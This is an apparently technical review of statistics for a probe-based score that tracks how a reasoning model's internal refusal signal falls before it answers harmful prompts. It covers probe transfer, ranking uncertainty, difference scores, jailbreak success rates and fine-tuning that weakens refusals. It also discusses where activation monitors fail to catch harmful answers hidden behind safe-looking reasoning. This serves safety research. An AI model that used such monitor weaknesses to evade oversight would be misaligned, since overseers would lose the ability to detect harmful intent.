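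Each model also needs its own null baseline, either from simulated flat signals or from benign prompts with the same ending. Models can then be compared by how far their scores on harmful prompts exceed their baselines. Estimating the baselines adds error. With 500 benign prompts per model, and scores that vary as much as those on harmful prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two models rises from 0.034 to 0.048.

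To put two probes on the same scale, which a baseline does not do, the researcher can run both models on common reference prompts that each clearly refuses or clearly answers, then divide each fall by the gap between the two groups' average readings. Suppose refusals average 6 logits and ordinary answers −4 in one model, while in another they average 3 and −2. A fall of 3 logits is then 30% of the first model's gap, and a fall of 2 logits is 40% of the second's. The second model has the larger fall relative to its own range, although its raw score is smaller. Dividing by the gap cancels the effect of the length of the probe's weights, because longer weights increase the fall and the gap by the same factor. The reference readings should come from the same kinds of position as the peak and the endpoint.

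#### Using one probe for several models

Another option is to apply one probe to all the models, but this does not work directly when the models are unrelated. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The probes performed at chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and activations of the same size.

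Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared reference examples, which gave different models a common set of coordinates. A probe trained on these angles to recognise unsafe answers to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset had an AUROC of 0.949 on its own model and 0.864 on others. But probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct failed to transfer to GPT-OSS-20B, where their AUROC was 0.524, compared with about 0.785 for probes trained on that model. A low, flat trajectory from a transferred probe could therefore mean that the probe has failed, not that the model has no signal.

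Probes transfer more easily between related models. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and a chat model. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar alarming words, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Yin and colleagues repaired the two smallest distilled models, so a shared probe could help compare those models with their chat versions. This comparison would need further testing, because Tsatsos read the signal at the end of the prompt, not during the reasoning.

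A probe's AUC can stay stable while the scale of its scores changes. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88–98% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts. A shared probe could therefore understate the fall from peak to endpoint more in one model than in another, even if it ranked prompts equally well in both.

#### Pairing the prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts, so that a difference in D cannot come from one model getting harder prompts. The researcher then subtracts one model's score from the other's for each prompt and analyses the differences. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit in each model and a correlation of 0.5 between models. With 500 prompts, pairing lowers the standard error of the mean difference from 0.063 to 0.045 logits.

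Pairing cannot remove maximum bias, and it can make a biased comparison look more convincing. With these standard errors, the artificial gap of 0.34 logits would be nearly 8 standard errors with pairing, compared with about 5 without it. Researchers should therefore correct for length, noise and scale before relying on the extra precision from pairing.

### How certain is a ranking?

Statisticians studied rankings of schools and hospitals long before anyone ranked language models. *Turning the tables* recounts that Goldstein and Spiegelhalter warned in 1996 about poor data, uncertain ranks and conclusions drawn from small changes in rank. In *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, Marshall and Spiegelhalter called institutional ranks "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance".

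A list of ranks does not show how close the scores are. In *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009) estimated the expected rank of 13 Dutch fertility clinics after allowing for chance. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and some clinics were nearly tied. They also calculated "rankability", which is reliability applied to clinics instead of people or prompts.

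#### Confidence sets for ranks

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed measuring uncertainty in ranks by resampling the data, for instance with the bootstrap. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2020), Mogstad, Romano and colleagues explain that this works poorly when some true values are close together. Each resample starts from the observed scores, which noise has already spread apart, so nearly equal competitors can look more distinct than they are.

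Their own method compares every pair. For a chosen model, the researcher computes its difference from each of the others, with confidence intervals wide enough that all of them are right together 95% of the time. With p models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models that are significantly higher

worst possible rank = p − number of models that are significantly lower

Mogstad and colleagues illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton came third. One area was significantly higher, one was significantly lower, and the other two were too close or too imprecisely measured to distinguish from it. Trenton's true rank could therefore be second, third or fourth.

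The wider intervals are necessary because a ranking involves many comparisons. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so if all the models were equal, separate tests at the 5% level would produce about six false differences on average.

The resulting sets can be wide even with good data. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to school students' mathematics scores from the 2018 PISA tests in 37 countries. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, but its true rank could be anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have been in the top five. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the same approach for language models and describes the order of each pair of models as statistically resolved or unresolved.

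#### Choosing the unit

The width of these sets depends on what the researcher treats as one independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, the ranking looked certain. When they treated each subject as one observation, many ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second accounts for the possibility that other subjects would favour different models.

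For a ranking by D, the equivalent of a subject might be a kind of harm, such as fraud or weapons. A researcher with 500 prompts from ten kinds of harm has 500 observations for a claim about those ten kinds, but only ten for a claim about harmful requests in general.

Neuhof and Benjamini also recommend testing whether a difference exceeds a chosen margin, such as two percentage points of accuracy, rather than zero. For D, the margin could be large enough to cover the effect of any differences in length, noise or scale that the researcher cannot rule out. In the opening example, a margin of 0.4 logits would prevent the false finding.

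### The score of the apparent winner

A researcher may also want to know how large the drop is in the top-ranked model, not just whether its rank is correct. That model's average is likely to be too high, as are the scores of prompts selected for a large D.

Suppose 16 models have the same true average and each estimate has a standard error of 0.03. The highest estimate will be about 0.053 too high on average. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around it will contain the true value only 67% of the time, because it misses whenever any of the 16 estimates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) uses a similar example to show that an interval designed for a model chosen in advance fails when the model is chosen by its result.

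*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) presents estimates that are equally likely to be too high or too low after accounting for selection, and intervals that remain valid for the selected winner. The correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) adapts to the amount of selection bias, so a model far ahead of the rest, which would have won almost regardless of noise, gets little correction. A simpler solution is to measure the top model again on new prompts.

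All these methods assume that each model's estimate was unbiased before anyone chose a winner. They would treat the 0.34 logits caused by longer traces as a real difference, and a second measurement would have the same bias.

### Testing a ranking with other settings

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by a score based on their activations and tests how some methodological choices affect that score. The score is meant to indicate how easily further training could weaken a model's refusals. It sums over layers instead of subtracting an endpoint from a peak, but it raises similar problems of comparison.

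At each layer, the method finds a direction along which activations vary much more in the safety-trained model than in its base version. It measures how far apart harmful and benign prompts lie along that direction, in standard deviations. It then multiplies this separation by 1 minus the absolute cosine between the direction and a reference direction for refusal, so that separation along the reference direction counts for less. The final score is the sum of these results across layers, each weighted in proportion to the layer's depth.

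The sum depends on how many layers a model has. With L layers, the weights add up to (L + 1)/2, or 16.5 for 32 layers and 32.5 for 64. A 64-layer model would therefore have a sum about twice as large as a 32-layer model with the same pattern of separation. If the published scores follow this formula exactly, dividing each by its total weight would move Qwen-2.5-14B from 5th of 16 models to about 11th, and Qwen-2.5-32B from 10th to 14th.

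#### Other layer weights

Lee and colleagues tried three other sets of weights on eight models, using prompts in each model's chat format. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in rank, which can be calculated from the correlation.

| Layer weights | Rank correlation with the original | Typical change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all layers | 0.690 | 1.8 places |
| Rising exponentially | 0.857 | 1.2 places |
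| Second half of the layers only | 0.881 | 1.1 places |

A typical shift of nearly two places is large in a list of eight. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, still had a higher median score than the others under all four sets of weights. But this compares only three models with five, and the models also differ in other ways.

#### Other prompt formats

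The prompt format had a larger effect on peak separation, the largest separation that Lee and colleagues found in any layer. Three models appear in both their raw-text results and their chat-format results:

| Model | Peak separation, raw text | Peak separation, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 3.65 | 2.52 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 3.08 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.72 | 6.16 |

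Changing the format reversed the order of all three. In Nous-Hermes, the peak also moved from a late layer to the first of 32. Lee and colleagues note that an early peak can reflect the format of the input instead of the information used to produce a refusal. They advise comparing scores only when the prompt format and token position are the same.

The choice of token also affected the results. In five models with chat formatting, peak separation was 2.78–7.35 at the last token but only 0.20–0.26 at the first. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were almost level at the last token (7.35 and 7.32), but averaging over all tokens put Qwen well ahead (4.63 against 2.89).

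Even with fixed settings, sampling error leaves some ranks uncertain. Lee and colleagues measured separation for four models on prompts they had not used to find the direction. Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.23, Qwen-2.5-7B 2.97, Gemma-2-9B 2.88 and Mistral-7B-v0.3 2.71. If we treat the estimates as independent and roughly normal and apply the method of Mogstad and colleagues, we can order only one of the six pairs, placing Llama above Mistral. Llama could rank from first to third and Mistral from second to fourth, while Qwen and Gemma could take any position.

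#### Does the ranking predict anything?

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned seven models on harmless examples and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. Five of the models were safe before fine-tuning. After training on 200 examples, four of these five complied every time, while Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest score, complied 68% of the time on average. Gemma would still have the lowest score of the five if each score were divided by total layer weight.

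Gemma had the lowest score and was the one model that did better, but this is weak evidence that the score predicts vulnerability. If scores were unrelated to the outcome, the model that did better would still have had the lowest score one time in five. Gemma's advantage also appeared only with the largest training set. After training on 10, 25, 50, 100 or 150 examples, it complied every time.

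## Testing whether the score adds anything to its parts

A score can rank prompts and models consistently and still be unnecessary. If D predicts which prompts lead to harmful answers, the endpoint alone might predict them just as well. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for what a score adds to a prediction beyond the information already available, here the peak and the endpoint.

### Correlations that come from subtraction

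A researcher may want to know whether signals with higher peaks also fall further. Correlating D with the peak looks like the obvious test, but the peak is part of D. Write X for the peak and Y for the endpoint, and suppose that they are unrelated and have the same standard deviation σ. The covariance of D and X is then σ², and D has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

correlation of D with X = σ² / (σ × σ√2) = 1/√2 = 0.71

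The same calculation gives −0.71 for D and the endpoint. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) calls this mathematical coupling, which occurs whenever one variable is part of another. It describes trials of blood-pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial pressure seemed to benefit most, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

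If the peak and endpoint have equal standard deviations and a correlation of r, D's correlation with the peak is √((1 − r)/2), or 0.50 when r is 0.5. Zero is therefore the wrong null value for this correlation. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) gives other null values for a similar problem in stroke research, where patients with worse initial impairment appear to recover more.

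Coupling can also make D look like a useful predictor. Suppose the rate of harmful answers correlates −0.60 with the endpoint and not at all with the peak. If the peak and endpoint are uncorrelated and have equal spread, D will have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.42 with the rate of harmful answers. Across 500 prompts, that correlation would be highly significant, even though the peak adds only noise.

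### Oldham's remedy

In 1962 Oldham proposed correlating the difference with the average of the two measurements instead of with one of them. The covariance of the difference and the sum is

cov(X − Y, X + Y) = σX² − σY²

The covariance between the difference and the sum of two measurements is zero when their variances are equal, whatever their correlation. Using the average instead of the sum halves the covariance but leaves the correlation between the difference and the sum unchanged. Oldham's method therefore tests whether the spread changed between the two measurements. For example, the spread of blood pressure stays the same if everyone's pressure falls by about the same amount, but shrinks if patients with high pressure improve most.

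D violates the method's starting assumption, because a maximum and a single reading have different variances even when the signal is flat. For flat signals of 100 readings with independent normal errors and the same level on every prompt, the maximum has a variance of 0.18σ² and the last reading a variance of σ², where σ is now the standard deviation of the errors. Oldham's correlation would then be about −0.69 instead of zero, so a researcher would have to compare the observed correlation with that of simulated flat signals.

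Saturation causes a related problem, because peaks have little room to vary when probabilities are near 1. Goldsmith and colleagues note that a ceiling on the scale can reduce the spread, and Oldham's method cannot distinguish this from a real link between the starting level and the change.

Selection can also make Oldham's method give wrong results. *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean* (Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues, 2020) simulated a weight-loss programme that admitted only men with a high body mass index. Although the programme worked equally well at every starting weight, the method found a significant relationship in every simulated sample, because regression to the mean had widened the spread. In simulations where heavier men did lose more, the estimated correlation had the wrong sign. Comparing the programme with an untreated control group brought the false-positive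 rate back to about 5%. A researcher who keeps only prompts with a high refusal plateau creates the same problem.

Even without selection, Oldham's method answers a slightly different question from the original one. It relates change to the average level, not to the starting level. In simulations of children's growth, Chiolero and colleagues found that it misjudged the relationship with the starting level in most scenarios. Blomqvist's method, which corrects for measurement error directly, was accurate when the amount of error was known. Adapted to a drop, it is

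corrected slope = (observed slope − k) / (1 − k)

where the slope is the increase in the drop for each unit of peak, and k is the share of the peak's variance that comes from error. If the observed slope is 0.50 and the peak has a reliability of 0.70, k is 0.30 and the corrected slope is 0.29. The formula assumes that errors in the peak and the endpoint are independent, which readings from the same probe and trace may not be.

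### A regression with a restriction

Both methods concern the relationship between a drop and the level it started from. Predicting an outcome Z, such as how often a prompt leads to harmful answers, requires a different test. Using D as the predictor gives

Z = b₀ + b·D = b₀ + b·X − b·Y

Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, treats this as a special case of a regression on both parts:

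Z = b₀ + b₁·X + b₂·Y

The two equations are the same only if b₁ = −b₂. Using D therefore assumes that raising the peak by 0.10 has the same effect on the prediction as lowering the endpoint by 0.10. Fitting separate coefficients lets us test that assumption.

In organisational psychology, researchers subtract, for example, what employees expected of a job from what they experienced. The difference often correlates with job satisfaction, which researchers took as evidence that meeting employees' expectations makes them satisfied. But *Ten Difference Score Myths* (Edwards, 2001) cites regressions with separate coefficients for expectations and experiences, in which satisfaction depended on experiences regardless of expectations. Similarly, a refusal score could correlate with harmful answers even if those answers depended only on the final reading.

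#### The reply of Tisak and Smith

Tisak and Smith defended difference scores in a published debate with Edwards. They argued that a difference can represent a concept that neither part represents alone, as when the gap between an employee's and a supervisor's descriptions of a job represents role conflict. They also objected that comparing a difference score with a regression on its parts was "inherently unfair", because the regression has more coefficients to adjust. In their view, researchers should choose a model to express a theory, not to fit the data as closely as possible.

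Edwards agrees that a difference is distinct from either part alone, but notes that the two parts together determine it completely. The difference also discards the signal's level. A refusal signal that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 has the same D as one that falls from 0.40 to 0.10, although the first model may still refuse and the second probably won't. Edwards regards the equal and opposite coefficients as a prediction of the theory, which researchers should test rather than assume.

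The objection about fairness is partly valid when a researcher fits and evaluates both models on the same data. Extra coefficients can never worsen the fit to that data, so part of any improvement may be due to chance. Edwards reports that relaxing the restrictions of several kinds of difference score nearly tripled the explained variance in job satisfaction, but some increase was guaranteed. Testing the models on new data removes this advantage. If the restriction is true, D should predict new data slightly better, because it requires estimating one fewer coefficient. The benefit is about 3% of the error variance with 30 prompts and 0.2% with 500, so it matters only in small samples.

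#### Running the test

Adding D to a linear regression that contains both the peak and the endpoint cannot improve it, because D is just the peak minus the endpoint. If D is added to the endpoint alone, a significant coefficient is also uninformative about the score itself, because the peak would have the same coefficient in a regression on peak and endpoint. The useful questions are whether adding the peak improves on the endpoint alone, and whether the coefficients of the peak and endpoint are equal and opposite.

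In an invented example with 500 prompts, the peak and endpoint have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.30. The rate of harmful answers has a correlation of 0.05 with the peak and −0.60 with the endpoint.

| Predictors | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Endpoint | 0.36 |
| D | 0.30 |
| Peak and endpoint | 0.42 |

The peak adds information, but D is worse than the endpoint alone because it gives the peak too much weight. In standard units, the fitted coefficients are 0.25 for the peak and −0.68 for the endpoint. They would sum to zero if the peak and endpoint deserved equal and opposite weights, as D assumes. Their sum is −0.42, with a standard error of about 0.04, which is clearly different from zero.

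The researcher should then fit all three models on some prompts and compare their predictions on others. Goldsmith and colleagues compare theories of stroke recovery in this way, using the median absolute error for patients left out of the fitting. If many prompts come from the same template, the researcher should hold out whole templates, or the test prompts will be near-copies of the training ones. With a very large dataset, the significance test can reject the restriction over a difference too small to affect predictions, so the held-out comparison matters more.

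Measurement error makes the coefficients harder to interpret. If the true peak and endpoint are unrelated and have equal and opposite effects, but the peak's reliability is 0.5 and the endpoint's is 0.9, the fitted coefficients will be in the ratio 5 to −9. The test would then reject the restriction even though it holds for the true scores. D would still be a poor choice for prediction, because the researcher has only the noisy scores.

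A saturated peak has the opposite effect. If peaks have a standard deviation of 0.02 and endpoints have one of 0.25, the peak's coefficient is about 12 times less precise than the endpoint's. The test may then fail to reject the restriction because the peaks hardly vary.

A suppression theory might also predict, for instance, that a low endpoint is dangerous only after a high peak. Neither D nor a simple regression on the peak and endpoint can capture this pattern, but adding the product of the two as a third predictor would test for it.

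### What trajectory features add

Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran the largest experiment on whether a trajectory predicts more than its last reading. They summarised each trajectory by several dozen features, including D, and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They compared it with the last reading from the same probe for each combination of seven models, four probe training sets and four test sets, making 112 comparisons. In the 34 where the last reading had an AUROC below 70 (on a scale where 50 is chance), the random forest did better every time, by 21.7 points on average.

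Some of that improvement has little to do with the shape of the trajectory. The table shows results for four models on the Aegis safety dataset. The probe and the classifier were both trained on another dataset, WildGuardMix. The third column shows the AUROC if low readings are counted as a sign of harm whenever the original AUROC is below 50.

| Model | Last reading | Last reading, reversed if below 50 | Trajectory classifier |
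|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 30.7 | 69.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.2 | 53.8 | 83.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 73.4 | 73.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 86.3 |

For Gemma-4-12B, the last reading ranked harmful answers below harmless ones more often than not. Reversing that ranking accounts for 38.6 of the 49.5 points gained. A classifier trained on the last reading alone could have learned to reverse it, if harmful answers also tended to rank lower in its training data. For Gemma-4-31B, reversing the ranking accounts for only 7.6 of the 37.3 points gained.

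The classifier also had better labels. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the probe on existing texts with the datasets' own labels, but trained the classifier on trajectories labelled by what the model did. The classifier could also use features from the prompt, before the reasoning began. A second classifier, trained on the same labels but given only the last reading, would separate the value of the other features from the value of the labels.

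Their analysis of when trajectories help is an example of mathematical coupling, because it correlates the last reading's AUROC with a gain calculated by subtracting that same AUROC from the classifier's. The correlations were −0.93 and −0.89 on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. If the two AUROCs were unrelated and the classifier's varied 40% as much across models as the last reading's, the subtraction alone would produce a correlation of −0.93. The large gains in weak settings are real improvements over the baseline, since errors of a few points in each AUROC could not produce an average gain of 21.7 points.

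Chrabąszcz and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered using SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The leading features for harmfulness included the last reading and its ratio to the maximum, while those for mathematical errors were measures of volatility, such as how often the trajectory crossed its own mean. No feature was in the top ten for both tasks.

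The ratio's importance is weak evidence that the peak helps to interpret the endpoint. When maxima are close to 1, the ratio nearly equals the last reading, and a random forest can divide the importance between two nearly identical features. The volatility result is less favourable to D, which ignores the order of all readings before the last. For mathematics, the classifier also came close to its best performance with only the first 5% of the reasoning, long before the final drop that D measures.

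These trajectories also differ from the refusal series because the probe reads a running maximum of each internal feature, so the last reading already contains information from earlier peaks. The probe's output can still fall when a feature with a negative weight reaches a new high. A fall in this series therefore means that evidence against harm has accumulated, not that earlier evidence of harm has faded.

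The experiment shows that a large set of trajectory features can improve on a weak last reading. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from D, or whether D would help in a series of separate token readings. There was also no clear benefit in the cases that matter most for detecting hidden intentions, where the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, or the reverse. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the last reading and the trajectory classifier each caught roughly 40% of these cases. The classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the differences were not significant.

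### Three accounts of where refusal is lost

Even if D improves predictions, it may not measure suppression. Three groups using different measurements have located the decisive moment for refusal at different points.

| Study | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | A refusal probe's reading at each token | The reading falls in the last few tokens of the reasoning |
| Yang and colleagues | Strength of refusal directions, compared with a related model | The gap between the models widens at the first generated token |
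| Ri and colleagues | How well activations predict the eventual answer | The answer is already predictable at the first token of the reasoning |

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three distilled reasoning models, each with a related chat model. The researchers extracted directions associated with refusal from the chat model and measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along them, averaged over layers. On harmful prompts, this refusal signal was similar in both models while the models processed the request. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat model but dropped sharply in the reasoning model.

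To measure this, they calculated how much the gap between the models changed from the last prompt token to the first generated one, and divided it by the average size of the four readings. Over 100 harmful prompts, the average change was 189%, 20% and 100% for the three pairs. Both positions are fixed in advance, so the measure avoids the bias of taking a maximum. But the gap can widen when the chat model's signal rises or when the reasoning model's falls.

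A chat model's first token begins its answer, while a reasoning model's first token begins its reasoning and is usually a word like "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues found that such openings were common even when the model eventually refused. A low refusal signal at that token may therefore reflect a common way to start reasoning rather than a decision to comply.

Their interventions show that the position still matters. On StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, forcing the reasoning to begin with a single safety-related token such as "Safety" cut the attack success rate from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. They also trained an artificial token to make the models safer. This token lowered the rates to 4.8% and 2.2% when placed at the start of the reasoning, but with a token trained the same way for the start of the prompt, the rates were 64.9%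 and 41.9%. These results establish that changing the first token can alter the outcome, but not that the natural drop there caused the harmful answers, since a reminder about safety might help whether or not the signal had fallen.

Ri and colleagues instead trained a probe on the first reasoning token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. On harmful prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 in four models, and the word at that position predicted refusal far less well. The information that predicts refusal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

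This result is compatible with a drop at the first token, because a signal can fall on every prompt and still distinguish the prompts the model will refuse from those it will comply with. Suppose the refusal reading is 0.90 at the end of every harmful prompt, then falls to 0.30 if the model will refuse and to 0.10 if it will comply. The reading after the drop would then predict the outcome perfectly.

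The late cliff is harder to reconcile with an early collapse. Yin and colleagues found a high refusal plateau during the reasoning of poorly aligned models, while Yang and colleagues argue that avoiding the initial drop keeps the signal higher throughout. But the two scales are not comparable. A probe trained on one model can give a high reading even when the signal is weaker than in a related chat model. Applying both measurements to the same traces would show whether they disagree.

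Ri and colleagues' result conflicts with the late cliff only if the cliff is supposed to mark a change of decision. Their probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliances) was 76–88%, so some late changes are possible. But in about 74% of the places where the written reasoning switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, at least 95% of the answers sampled from just before the switch already agreed. A switch in the text therefore usually didn't mark a change in behaviour, and the same could be true of a switch in a probe's reading.

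D cannot distinguish an early loss of refusal from a late one, because it does not measure when the fall happens. Anyone who reports D should therefore also report where in the series the fall happens, and say whether the series includes the prompt.

### What an intervention adds

A fall in a probe's reading and a harmful answer can occur together without one causing the other. To test for causation, an intervention holds the earlier text fixed, changes one thing and measures how the answers change. The refusal-cliff study did this by ablating heads in the model, and *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did it by changing the text of mathematical reasoning.

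They began by measuring the model's chance of success directly. At each token, they sampled 64 continuations and counted how many reached the correct answer. They called a token a cliff token if the success rate fell across it by more than

0.1 + 1.645 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/64 + p₂(1 − p₂)/64)

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the token. The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the threshold is higher where the estimates are noisier. A fall from 0.69 to 0.34, for example, is 0.35, well above its threshold of 0.24.

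For each failed solution with a cliff token, Ko and colleagues then compared two sets of new continuations, one starting just before the first cliff token, so the model could choose a different token, and one starting just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, 60% of single attempts succeeded when they started before the token and 23% when they started after it. With 64 attempts starting before the token, the model solved every problem in every combination of model and dataset that had cliff tokens.

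Using new continuations kept regression to the mean from inflating the effect.

Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token, 32.4% still reached the correct answer. In one of these, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. If its success rate ended at 1, D would be zero despite both falls.

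Some of the cliff tokens are probably false alarms. The success rate before a token is the probability-weighted average of the success rates after each token the model might choose next. If the model chooses a token with probability p, the true success rate can fall by at most 1 − p. Yet 9% to 48% of the cliff tokens, depending on the model, had a probability above 0.99. The true fall at those tokens cannot exceed 0.01, so the measured falls of more than 0.1 must come from sampling noise or some other difference between the two sets of continuations. When the true success rate is 0.5, noise alone exceeds the threshold at roughly 0.3% of tokens, which adds up over a long solution. Ko and colleagues found that training on these near-certain tokens helped less than training on the others, as we would expect if many were false alarms.

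The same limit applies to the refusal cliff. Once a model has started the thinking-end template, the remaining tokens are almost certain, so its chance of refusing can hardly change across them. If a probe falls from 0.80 to 0.20 within the template, the two readings cannot both estimate that chance accurately, although the activations may have changed.

If the model really became less likely to refuse, the change would have to happen at a token it might not have chosen, such as the closing marker that ends the reasoning. To test for this, a researcher could sample answers starting at the peak of the refusal signal, just before the closing marker and just after the template, and count the refusals from each point. If the model refuses in 80% of the answers sampled at the peak and 20% of those sampled after the template, its behaviour changed along with the signal.
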